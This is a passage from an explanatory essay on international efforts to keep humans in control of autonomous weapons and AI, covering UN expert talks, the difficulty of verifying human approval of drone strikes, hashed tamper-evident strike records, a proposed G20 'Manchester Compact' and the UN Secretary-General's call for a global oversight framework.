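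The experts' final report weakened the draft further. Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) says the report affirms that compliance with the law requires human control and judgement. But Russia, the United States and some other states insisted on changes, and the final version no longer mentioned predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. ICRC (2026), a Red Cross paper written shortly before, had described these requirements as a way to apply the existing ban on indiscriminate attacks. Losing traceability matters particularly for consultation, because an investigator can't establish whether a person approved an attack if the weapon kept no record of it.

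### Can anyone check that a weapon waits?

Inspectors can count missile silos, which are large and don't move, but they may not be able to tell by looking at a drone whether it waits for a person's approval. An army can remove that step with a software update. Reading the software wouldn't settle the matter, because a state could install a different version the day after an inspection. States also have good reason to keep the code secret, since an enemy could use it to deceive or jam the weapon. According to a United Nations transcript, Türkiye stated just before the experts adopted their report that it understood nothing in the report to require states to share source code or training data.

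In the same session, the chair explained that the group's definition depends on what a weapon can do. A drone that can attack without human approval would therefore count as autonomous even if its owner promised to leave the approval setting on. The setting matters less under this definition, but inspectors would still have to find out what the drone can do.

A drone's hardware gives some evidence of whether a person approves its attacks. If it has no radio receiver and no cable, nobody can approve an attack after launch. A receiver is much weaker evidence that someone does, because the drone may attack without waiting for an answer.

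Records of each attack could help more, and in 2013 the physicists Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed that armies keep them in a tamper-evident form. The weapon would store what the operator saw and ordered, and when. Software would compute a short code, called a hash, from the record, and the state would deposit the hash with an international body. Any later change to the record would produce a different hash. If another government questioned a strike, investigators could ask for the full record and recalculate the hash. A match would show that nobody had edited the record since the deposit. However, the state could have falsified the record beforehand, or deposited nothing for an attack it wanted to hide.

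An honest record would also show only that someone had pressed a button. Investigators could learn something from the timing, since an operator who approved 180 targets in an hour spent at most 20 seconds on each, on average. But the threat of ending cooperation deters cheating only if rivals discover it quickly, and investigators might not see the records until after the war, when the army had already gained whatever it could from hurrying.

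Governments that want rules they can verify may do better to set standing limits on where and for how long a weapon operates than to require human approval that nobody can observe. A drone's battery restricts how long it can search, and wreckage shows where it struck. Standing limits could reduce the danger to civilians, but they wouldn't restore a person's decision before each attack.

### The Manchester Compact and a global framework

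On 30 November 2026 Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of major economies, to seek a "Manchester Compact". The agreement would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use, according to the UK Prime Minister's Office in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026).

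G20 leaders normally issue political declarations, so the compact would probably not be legally binding. Its effect on whether humans are consulted would depend on how the final text defines "human oversight". A government could meet a loose definition with an annual audit, or by having people supervise systems that act without consulting them. Burnham is particularly worried that AI could soon improve itself without human direction. To address this danger, the compact could require a named person to authorise each major training run, and its independent checks could confirm that the person had seen the safety evidence before doing so.

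Burnham has indicated that international principles should come before a dedicated British AI bill (Business Quarter, *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation*, 2026). Until governments write the principles into national law, a company that ignored them would face no penalty under the compact.

UN Secretary-General António Guterres made a broader appeal on 23 November, asking countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026). He can't impose such a framework, and he leaves office at the end of 2026, so a successor will have to pursue it. As with the compact, a general duty to manage risks would not oblige a state to consult a person about any particular decision. To do that, the framework would have to specify which decisions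 require consultation and what the person must examine.

Military AI will be the hardest part of either agreement. The United States and Russia, which resisted binding rules on autonomous weapons in Geneva, also belong to the G20. Britain could win their support more easily by leaving weapons out, but the compact would then not cover the decisions in which mistakes kill people most directly.
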